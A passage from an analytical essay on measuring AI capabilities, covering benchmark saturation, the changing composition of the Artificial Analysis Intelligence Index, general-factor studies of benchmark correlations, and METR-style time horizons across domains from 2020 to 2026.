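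Choosing questions because current models fail them also distorts the trend. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and designers test it once and keep the 500 or so that it gets wrong. It scores zero on the new benchmark, but if asked the same questions again, it would get about half of them right. This would look like rapid progress even though the model had not changed. In practice, only some failures are bad luck, so the effect is usually smaller.

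Strict scoring can also make a domain look weak. GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 marking criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2% when Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted the test. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would score about the same. Artificial Analysis also reported that Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, but completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full. Both scoring rules are valid, but a profile that uses partial credit in one domain and all-or-nothing marking in another will show a gap caused by the marking.

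### One index, rebuilt in about a year

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, and the tests it includes change quickly. Version 3.0, described in Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025), had ten tests. By late 2026, version 5.0 had nine, and none of the ten tests from version 3.0 remained unchanged.

| Version | Removed since the previous row | Added |
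|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition maths), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | GDPval-AA (professional documents and slides), CritPt (research physics), AA-Omniscience (factual recall) |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | IFBench (following instructions), older tests of terminal use and customer service | Harder tests of terminal use and customer service, a revised GDPval-AA |
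| 4.2 (September 2026) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 (late 2026) | Customer service, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 5.0 (late 2026) | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), Humanity's Last Exam, the original CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real codebases), Terminal-Bench-Science, a refined Humanity's Last Exam, a "hard subset" of a new CritPt |

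Artificial Analysis (2026) had good reasons for these changes. It removed IFBench because the test no longer separated the leading models, and removed GPQA Diamond three months later for the same reason. It also wanted more tests with secret questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for, and doubled their share of the index to 40% in version 4.2.

These are sensible choices for ranking the current models, but they make the scores useless as a time series. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the top score fell from 73 to 50 with version 4.0, which added tests that the best models still struggled with, such as CritPt, where the leading model scored 11.5%. The changes also affected the gaps between models. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, Claude Fable 5 fell from 60 to 50 and the Chinese model MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 42 to 26, so the gap between them grew from 18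 points to 24.

The mix of domains also changed. Two of the ten tests in version 3.0 of the index measured how well models work as agents. In version 5.0, tests that let the model use tools carry 70% of the weight, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Office work now has its own category, worth a quarter of the index. The index no longer has a test devoted to mathematics, so a profile based on it would leave out one of the domains where models have become strongest.

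The category scores aren't comparable over time either. GDP.pdf counted towards "General" in version 4.3 and "Knowledge Work" in 5.0, so a model's profile could change just because a test moved between categories.

### Linking old tests to new ones

One remedy is to link an old test to its replacement using models that took both, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Suppose a model scores 95% on the old coding test and 30% on the new one. If both tests respond equally to capability, the new one is 3.8 log-odds units harder. A later model that scores 60% on the new test would have scored about 98.5% on the old one. The linked series shows an improvement of 1.25 units between the two models, rather than a fall from 95% to 60%.

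The link between the old test and the new one is weakest when models are near the old test's ceiling, which is also when researchers most need it. If the old test has 100 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 0.9 units either way, about twice the margin at 70%. Researchers therefore need models that score in the middle range on both tests, so they have to introduce the new test before the old one saturates.

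They also need the old test to work the same way for every generation of models. *The Price of Intelligence* links its benchmarks through ten "anchor" tests that both older and newer models have taken. Of the nine it could check across release years, six seemed to work differently for models from different years, even after an adjustment for ceilings. One would expect this if some models had seen the questions in training, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

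Removing those six tests barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the distances between them far more. The paper uses those distances to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability fell, and in one version of the analysis, removing the tests lowered the estimate from 59% a year to 32%. Convergence also depends on distances, so a linked scale can give the wrong trend even when it ranks models consistently.

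Linking two coding tests doesn't put coding and vision on the same scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses a Progress Index that estimates general capability from many tests. This can keep the trend continuous when tests are replaced, but the index gives each model only one number, so it can't show whether capabilities are becoming more or less even across domains.

### Rerunning, repairing and dropping tests

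A more direct approach is to keep running old tests. Artificial Analysis planned to do this with IFBench after removing it from the index. A saturated test can still show that a new model has got worse at something, though it can't measure how much the model has improved.

Running new tests on old models would complete the record, but developers withdraw models. Claude Fable 5 was already unavailable when it ranked first on version 4.1 in June 2026. Testing is also expensive. On version 4.3, an average task cost $7.63 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra.

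The grading has to stay the same too. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one model gained 2.7 points. Artificial Analysis applied the changes to all its published results, which avoids a false jump between older and newer models.

When faulty questions lower a benchmark's ceiling, experts can look for them among the questions that the best models miss. Suppose a model gets 450 out of 500 questions right, and experts judge 30 of the 50 it missed to be faulty. Its corrected score is 450 out of 470, and its log-odds rise from 2.2 to 3.1. If they had judged 40 to be faulty, the log-odds would be 3.8. Near the ceiling, a disagreement about whether ten questions are faulty can therefore look like a large difference in capability.

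Checking only the questions that models missed also leaves in place any faulty ones that a model got "right", perhaps because it had memorised a wrong answer. If experts repair the coding test but not the vision test, coding will seem to have improved more than vision.

The last option is to drop tests that no longer separate models, using a rule chosen before anyone sees the trend. This stops researchers from picking the exclusions that suit their argument. *The Price of Intelligence* used a benchmark as an anchor only if it had at least 10 scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and the later scores had a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. Raising the minimum from 10 scores to 20 barely changed the paper's main result.

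Even a rule fixed in advance can be a bad one, as when the same paper's author overruled its rule for deciding whether to keep the final month of price data after finding that it tested for the wrong problem. Dropping saturated tests also hides strengths, much as clipping does in the jaggedness index, so researchers have to remove the same domains at every date and state which ones are missing. In a comparison of versions 3.0 and 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, competition mathematics would be one of the missing domains.

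## Whether benchmarks still rise and fall together

Researchers can check whether the same models do well on two benchmarks even if the benchmarks have no common scale. Correlations between benchmarks therefore avoid some of the problems of measuring spread, and several groups have published them. If one general ability lifts every domain, models should rank in much the same order on every test. Those rankings should be growing less similar if domains have begun to advance separately.

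### From a table of scores to a general factor

Benchmark scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually begin by standardising each column, which means turning its scores into z-scores relative to the other models instead of to people. Two columns have a correlation of 1 if their entries rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no tendency to rise and fall together.

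In principal component analysis, researchers look for the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the difference between models as a single number can. This is the first principal component. If all its weights are positive, a model raises its total by doing better on any test, and the component behaves like Spearman's general factor. Its share of the total variance depends on the correlations. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, then

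share = (1 + (K − 1)r)/K

With four benchmarks, the share is 25% when the correlation r is 0 and 92.5% when r is 0.9. When r is 0.5, the share is 75% with two benchmarks but only 54% with twelve, so shares are hard to compare across studies that use different numbers of benchmarks.

Factor analysis is similar, but it sets aside the part of each benchmark's variance that no other benchmark shares, such as variance from luck or an odd answer format. With either method, researchers must decide how many components or factors are real. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps only those larger than random data of the same size would usually produce.

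### A shared ranking is not an even profile

Standardising the scores removes each column's average, and readers need those averages to judge whether a model is worse at one domain than another. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 20 |
| C | 80 | 30 |
| D | 70 | 71 |
| E | 71 | 70 |
| F | 72 | 71 |

Among models A, B and C, text and image scores have a correlation of 1, and a single number accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet each model scores 50 points higher on text. Models D, E and F are almost equally good at both, but the correlation between their text and image scores is 0 because the only remaining differences are trivial.

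The gap can also grow without changing the correlation. If A, B and C each gained ten points on text and none on images, the correlation would still be 1.

Real models show the same combination. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in scores. They then gave ten models three psychological tests in text and image versions, and the models did consistently worse with images. One test involves finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on it with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text with no new information. People had no such trouble with images, and solved about 81% of pattern puzzles shown as pictures but only about 44% of those shown as symbols.

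Language models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be jagged, as models A, B and C show. A post on the *ADELE technical blog* argues that it is inconsistent to believe both, but the number of underlying capabilities describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how one model's abilities differ across domains.

No single ability scale fits both people and AI models. Ordinary people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in benchmarks such as ARC-AGI but are close to guessing on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore used four abilities, which predicted held-out scores much better than one ability did. It estimated that the best models rank above every group of people in scientific knowledge, including committees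 of experts, but below every group except average people on abstract puzzles. These estimates are uncertain because the table of human and model scores contains only 6% of the possible entries. In four of the ten runs, the models fell below average people on the puzzles too.

### How closely the rankings agree

Early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied only 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant factor that explained about 66% of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a later study that found eight factors among 60 models. The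 count depends heavily on which models and tests researchers include and which rule they use to decide how many factors to keep.

Calculating correlations between pairs of benchmarks doesn't require deciding how many factors to keep. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

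Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, though, and the wide range of model ages inflates some of the correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that this helps explain why time horizons correlate highly with other tests even though current models differ on them.

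The largest collection of benchmarks also shows strong agreement. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, so they also looked at smaller tables with no gaps. In these, the first component accounted for between 78% and 90% of the variance. When they hid half of a model's scores, they could predict the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points.

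### "Claudiness", and two explanations for the general factor

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for variation in benchmark scores that a general factor doesn't explain. He used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores using each model's closest matches. The first component, the general factor, accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights of similar size on a wide range of tests.

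The second component, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests of agentic work, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

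He used this result to ask whether AI is in the "deep" world, where benchmarks rise together because of a shared ability, or the "contingent" one, where developers improve each ability separately because customers want models that do everything.

AI has resembled both worlds at different times. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as expected in the contingent world. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of web text, beat specialised systems at one language task after another, which looked much more like the deep world.

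Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) had reported that the mathematics gap may be narrowing. But that wouldn't favour either world unless someone knew how much extra work Anthropic had put into mathematics.

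Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second component that separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search. They cite evidence that such a component can reflect how much developers trained a model for each kind of task, which would fit the contingent world. But many of the mathematics and search tests are newer than the coding tests, so the component may partly separate old benchmarks from new ones.

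Burnham suggests that a better test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it still follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training. Benchmarks that the best models fail also tend to attract more attention than those they pass, which would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

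The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues used are close to what Burnham had in mind, but the results are mixed. Models' average scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, while the correlation for the picture puzzles alone was 0.09. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that second correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, which is too wide to show whether picture-puzzle scores rise with benchmark scores.

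### Taking out size and release date

Some of the general factor may arise because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. Three researchers have tried to remove this effect by estimating how much of each score follows from a model's size or release date and analysing what is left.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used results for thousands of openly available models on reasoning puzzles, such as tracking shuffled objects or recognising sarcasm. Krakauer collected published scores on five well-known tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which had 421 model configurations with enough scores on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear several times. Zhu's main analysis uses only the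 96 configurations with all 12 scores.

| Study | Data | Effect removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Number of parameters | Average correlation of 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | First component has 90% of the variance | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | First factor has 74.5% of the shared variance | 59.6% |

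In each case the general factor shrinks but remains large. The size of the drop is uncertain, at least in Zhu's data, where the estimate is 14.9 points and the 95% interval runs from a 33-point drop to a 5-point rise. When Zhu counted each model only once, the drop was 24 points.

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is an illusion produced by model size. He points out that one factor initially accounted for 72% of the shared variance, but three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% in an analysis that included size. However, that analysis also put the scores on a log-odds scale. When Kearns used log-odds without including size, the split was nearly the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore broke up mainly because of the change of scale. Size also explained slightly less than half of the variation in the original factor, so the factor can't be just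 a substitute for size.

Newer models are more capable, and if a general ability exists, much of its growth will track release dates. As Zhu points out, adjusting for release date removes real progress along with any coincidence of timing. The adjusted correlations show only whether models that beat others of the same age on one test also do better on the rest. Mostly they do. In Krakauer's data, all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated after the adjustment, with an average correlation of 0.71.

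### One factor or several

Zhu found that the answer can depend on the method used. Before looking at the scores, he chose parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, and it kept only one. The first component accounted for as much variance as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks combined. The second accounted for less variance than a single benchmark, well below what parallel analysis required.

Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. He was mainly interested in four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as preparing professional documents. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on these four, and three factors explained 81%. Several factors also predicted most of the remaining benchmarks better than the average did. The average did better when he used prediction methods based on decision trees,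 but those methods fitted the data less well.

The two results are compatible because a second factor must be larger than chance would usually produce in a table of that size to satisfy the rule, but a much weaker pattern can still improve predictions slightly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise predicted hidden scores best with two factors, and adding more factors made their predictions worse.

Even a single benchmark shows a trace of a second dimension. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed about 14 million answers from 1,000 open models to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Ability in science and technical subjects correlated at 0.965 with ability in the rest, but treating them as two abilities still predicted hidden answers better than treating them as one.

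Krakauer sees more specialisation beneath the general factor. Once he subtracted it from the scores, most pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, and he concluded that knowledge trades off against skills such as coding. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. The general factor gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so what is left of each model's scores adds up to about zero, and a model with a surplus on one benchmark must have a deficit elsewhere. With five benchmarks, this alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

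The leftover scores for competition mathematics and graduate science were still correlated at 0.59, and those for school arithmetic and short coding problems at 0.53. This suggests small clusters of related skills, though it's hard to be sure with only 19 models.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Most of these studies describe a single collection of models, so they can't show a trend. Krakauer's study is the exception. It includes 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but has scores for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. To compare periods, Krakauer used the models with scores on all four of the best-covered tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

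| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. In his account, developers at first all trained larger models on more data, so all abilities rose together. Then developers began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering, and abilities stopped rising together.

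The samples are too small to support the story, though it is plausible. Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models to see what unrelated benchmarks would produce, and the first component explained at least 64% of the variance in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a result more often. The last row of the table is therefore compatible with almost any relationship between the benchmarks, as Krakauer partly acknowledges when he calls it descriptive.

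The fall from 92% to 80% is based on slightly more data, but still too little to show a real change. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.73 among seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.73 with 80% probability would take about 56 models in each period. Averaging over six pairs reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but all six correlations come from the same few models.

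The periods also differ in ways that could lower the correlation without any specialisation. The period with the 92% share lasted 13 months and the next one only six, so general progress had more time to separate the earlier models. This weakens Krakauer's argument that release dates can't explain the fall because the models within a period are only a few months apart. Average scores on a five-test version also rose from 59% to 80%, and a narrower range of scores weakens correlations by itself.

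Krakauer's other way of tracking the factor shows almost no change. He started with the oldest models, added the rest in order of release and recalculated the first component each time. Its share stayed between 92% and 95%, peaking in early 2024 and ending at 93%. This method has the opposite problem. The early models never leave the sample, and their differences from later models keep the share high, so only a large change among recent models would move it much.

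More recent data show little sign of a collapse. The average correlation in Zhu's July 2026 snapshot was 0.79, far above the 0.43 in Krakauer's last period. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Zhu's sample covers different benchmarks and a wider range of models, and includes some models at several settings. But if abilities had diverged as sharply as the fall to 64% suggests, Zhu's sample, which is more than 20 times as large, should show some sign of it.

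Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this more directly. They predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only models released earlier and five of each new model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points, barely higher than the 4.6 points in their ordinary test. If the relations between benchmarks had changed a lot from one generation to the next, data from older models would have predicted the newer models' scores poorly. However, about four in five of the scores were reported by developers, who choose which benchmark results to publish.

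On this evidence, scores on different benchmarks still largely rise and fall together. Models also differ in smaller ways that a single score doesn't capture, but nobody has shown that those differences have grown since 2023. The decline that Krakauer reports may be real, but confirming it would require testing dozens of models from each period on the same benchmarks.

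## Whether the gap between fast and slow domains has widened since 2020

Showing whether the gap between domains has widened requires capability levels for several domains, on one scale, at more than one date. Correlations between benchmarks aren't enough, because they don't measure how well models do in each domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* was an early attempt. In July 2025 it compared nine benchmarks, covering areas including software, competition mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving.

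### Estimating horizons from published scores

METR did not run new experiments. It collected published scores, estimated how long each task takes a person, and fitted this curve:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, c is the chance of guessing the right answer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope β measures how much harder longer tasks are. On METR's own software tasks it averages about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. Ignoring guessing, a model has a 23% chance of succeeding at a task four times as long as its horizon.

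Where a benchmark had separate scores for easier and harder tasks, METR could estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. For the others it had only an overall score, so it assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take a person 4 minutes and half take 16. A score of 50% implies a horizon of 8 minutes whatever the slope, but a score of 80% implies about 45 minutes if β is 0.6 and 23 minutes if it is 1.2. Both of these horizons are longer than the longest task.

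The human times were often rough too. For one mathematics benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa attempted 28 problems against a timer and solved 24. For driving, METR took the average distance Tesla owners reported before a person had to take over and converted it to minutes using assumed speeds.

METR left out video because longer videos were barely harder for models, so a time horizon means little there. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

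In software, mathematics and science, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driving system grew most slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

### Whether the slow domains were the weak ones

The fastest benchmark, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, had a doubling time of about three months. In a year its horizon would grow 16-fold while Tesla's grew 1.5-fold, so the ratio between them would change by a factor of about 10.5. This factor is sensitive to small differences in the doubling times, and would be 17 if they were 2.5 months for the mock AIME and 17 months for Tesla.

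That is a very large difference in growth rates, but it widens the gap only if the faster domain is already ahead. Suppose mathematics and driving both have a horizon of 100 minutes today and each grows at a constant rate. Over the past year the gap closed, as mathematics rose from 6 minutes and driving from 66. Over the next year it will widen, as mathematics reaches 27 hours and driving reaches 2.5 hours.

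METR's results look more like this crossing than like a weak domain falling steadily behind. Computer use was the only clearly weak domain, and it was not improving slowly. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take nearly two years at one doubling every four months, and METR also put computer use about two years behind. If both domains kept doubling at that pace, the ratio and the lag would stay the same.

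Driving improved slowly, but its horizon was not unusually short. It is also weak evidence about capability profiles, because Tesla's system is not a language model and METR thinks Tesla's rival Waymo is probably far ahead.

The sample of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Nearly all of them are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train for, and they barely test the main skills of managers or nurses. METR said it had too few weak domains to tell whether such domains generally catch up or stagnate.

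### The weak domain a year later

AI agents have since caught up with people on short computer tasks. The OSWorld benchmark tests how well agents complete tasks on a desktop computer using a mouse and keyboard. When Xie and colleagues introduced it in 2024, the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in a repaired version of the benchmark. Many of the early failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks, a narrow fault that developers could fix.

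But software was also advancing. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a software horizon of about 12 hours. If a typical OSWorld task takes a person two and a half minutes, METR's method converts a score of 75% into a horizon of about nine minutes, about 80 times shorter than the software horizon. This gap is within the range of 40 to 100 times that METR found in 2025.

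This calculation is rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would put the ratio anywhere between 35 and 440. Still, the two measures give different results. AI models met an ordinary human standard for computer use that they had missed by 60 points two years earlier, but the gap between computer use and software, measured in doublings, may not have shrunk.

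Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's software data and found that tasks taking humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows the same pattern, its horizon of about nine minutes is still within the easier range, and its recent doublings represent less progress than software's.

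### Faster progress since 2024

Progress in some domains has sped up since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

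Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike most of the settings developers train for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. If so, gaps could open quickly. For example, if two domains have equal horizons that double every seven months, and one then starts doubling every three and a half months, its horizon will be about 11 times as long as the other's after two years.

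The fast domains in that comparison have kept improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, whereas in March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

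These growth rates are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If two domains had errors that large in opposite directions, the ratio of their horizons would be wrong by a factor of about five at every date, but the ratio's growth rate would still be right. Nielsen found that with school tests, a gap at one date was more reliable than a change in that gap. His result differs because he allowed the test scale to stretch unevenly, whereas a constant error in human times shifts every horizon by the same proportion.

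### Proofs and judgement

The greatest contrast in 2026 is between proving theorems and judging ideas. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In December, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. In 2020, GPT-3 could not reliably multiply two-digit numbers.

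Models have done much less well at judging research proposals. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton described *TASTE*, a test in which a model sees 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and picks the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near 50%, the score expected from guessing, and a third scored below 50%.

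With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The newer models may therefore be no worse than the older one, which may have been barely better than chance. But the scores show no sign of the improvement that the same generation of models made in mathematics.

The two kinds of result also count success differently. A model can attempt a proof many times and needs only one correct attempt, because mathematicians or a proof checker can discard the others. *TASTE* measures how often a model is right, and no program can pick out its good judgements. Part of the contrast therefore comes from whether the work allows this filtering. Even in mathematics, a model's judgement about which conjecture is worth pursuing might be no better than its judgement on *TASTE*.

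Models have improved at other judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers score the designs. Designs from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", while those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above" it. METR's staff still did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

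### Benchmarks and real work

A gap may also be opening between clean and messy tasks in the same field. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at a success rate of 80%, METR-style horizons extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found on its own research work, and 41 times longer than Google's internal figure. It also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted.

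Some of the 33-fold difference may come from whose working time is used. METR times people who are new to a task, and they can be much slower than staff who know the code. If OpenAI's figures reflect how long experienced staff need, they would give a much shorter time for the same task. That wouldn't explain why the gap grew, but the comparison covers only four months.

Performance also varied widely within OpenAI's research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Even in software, supposedly one of AI's strongest domains, a single time horizon hides a lot of variation.

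Epoch AI tried a similar experiment on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, although they top its capabilities index. These results show a gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work, but they cover too short a time to show how it has changed.

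### Ten abilities in GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) compares two generations of models across a much wider set of abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, following a long-established theory of intelligence, and scores each out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
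|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 2.7 points to 3.1, so by this measure GPT-5 was slightly more uneven. But the rise depends entirely on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it after the conversation ends. Both models scored zero on it. Without that ability, the standard deviation is 2.7 for GPT-4 and 2.6 for GPT-5.

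Three of the four abilities that started at zero made large gains, as people who expect weak domains to catch up would predict. The fourth did not change, and neither did speed or memory retrieval. The scores also miss some divergence because they are capped at 10. GPT-5 got 10 for mathematics, and a model that solves famous open problems would get the same score.

### Six domains from 2020 to 2026

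Comparing models with both ordinary adults and experts in each domain avoids that ceiling. The table uses results for the best general-purpose models of each period. The software horizons for GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from Kwa and colleagues.

| Domain | 2020 | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Below ordinary adults: 29% of two-digit multiplications | Below educated adults: 4 points out of 10 | Beyond most experts: solves famous open problems |
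| Software | Below programmers: horizon of 9 seconds | Below programmers: 5 minutes | Matches or beats skilled programmers on most of METR's tests: up to 27 hours |
| Picture puzzles | None: text only | Far below ordinary adults: about 3 standard deviations under the average on an IQ test | Around the adult average: 75% against 64% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Using a desktop computer | None | Far below ordinary adults: 12% against 72% | Around ordinary adults on short tasks: 75% against 72% |
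| Household chores | None | No comparable test | Below ordinary adults: no laundry loaded, even in simulation |
| Judging research proposals | No comparable test | No comparable test | Below experts: at best 60% against 77% |

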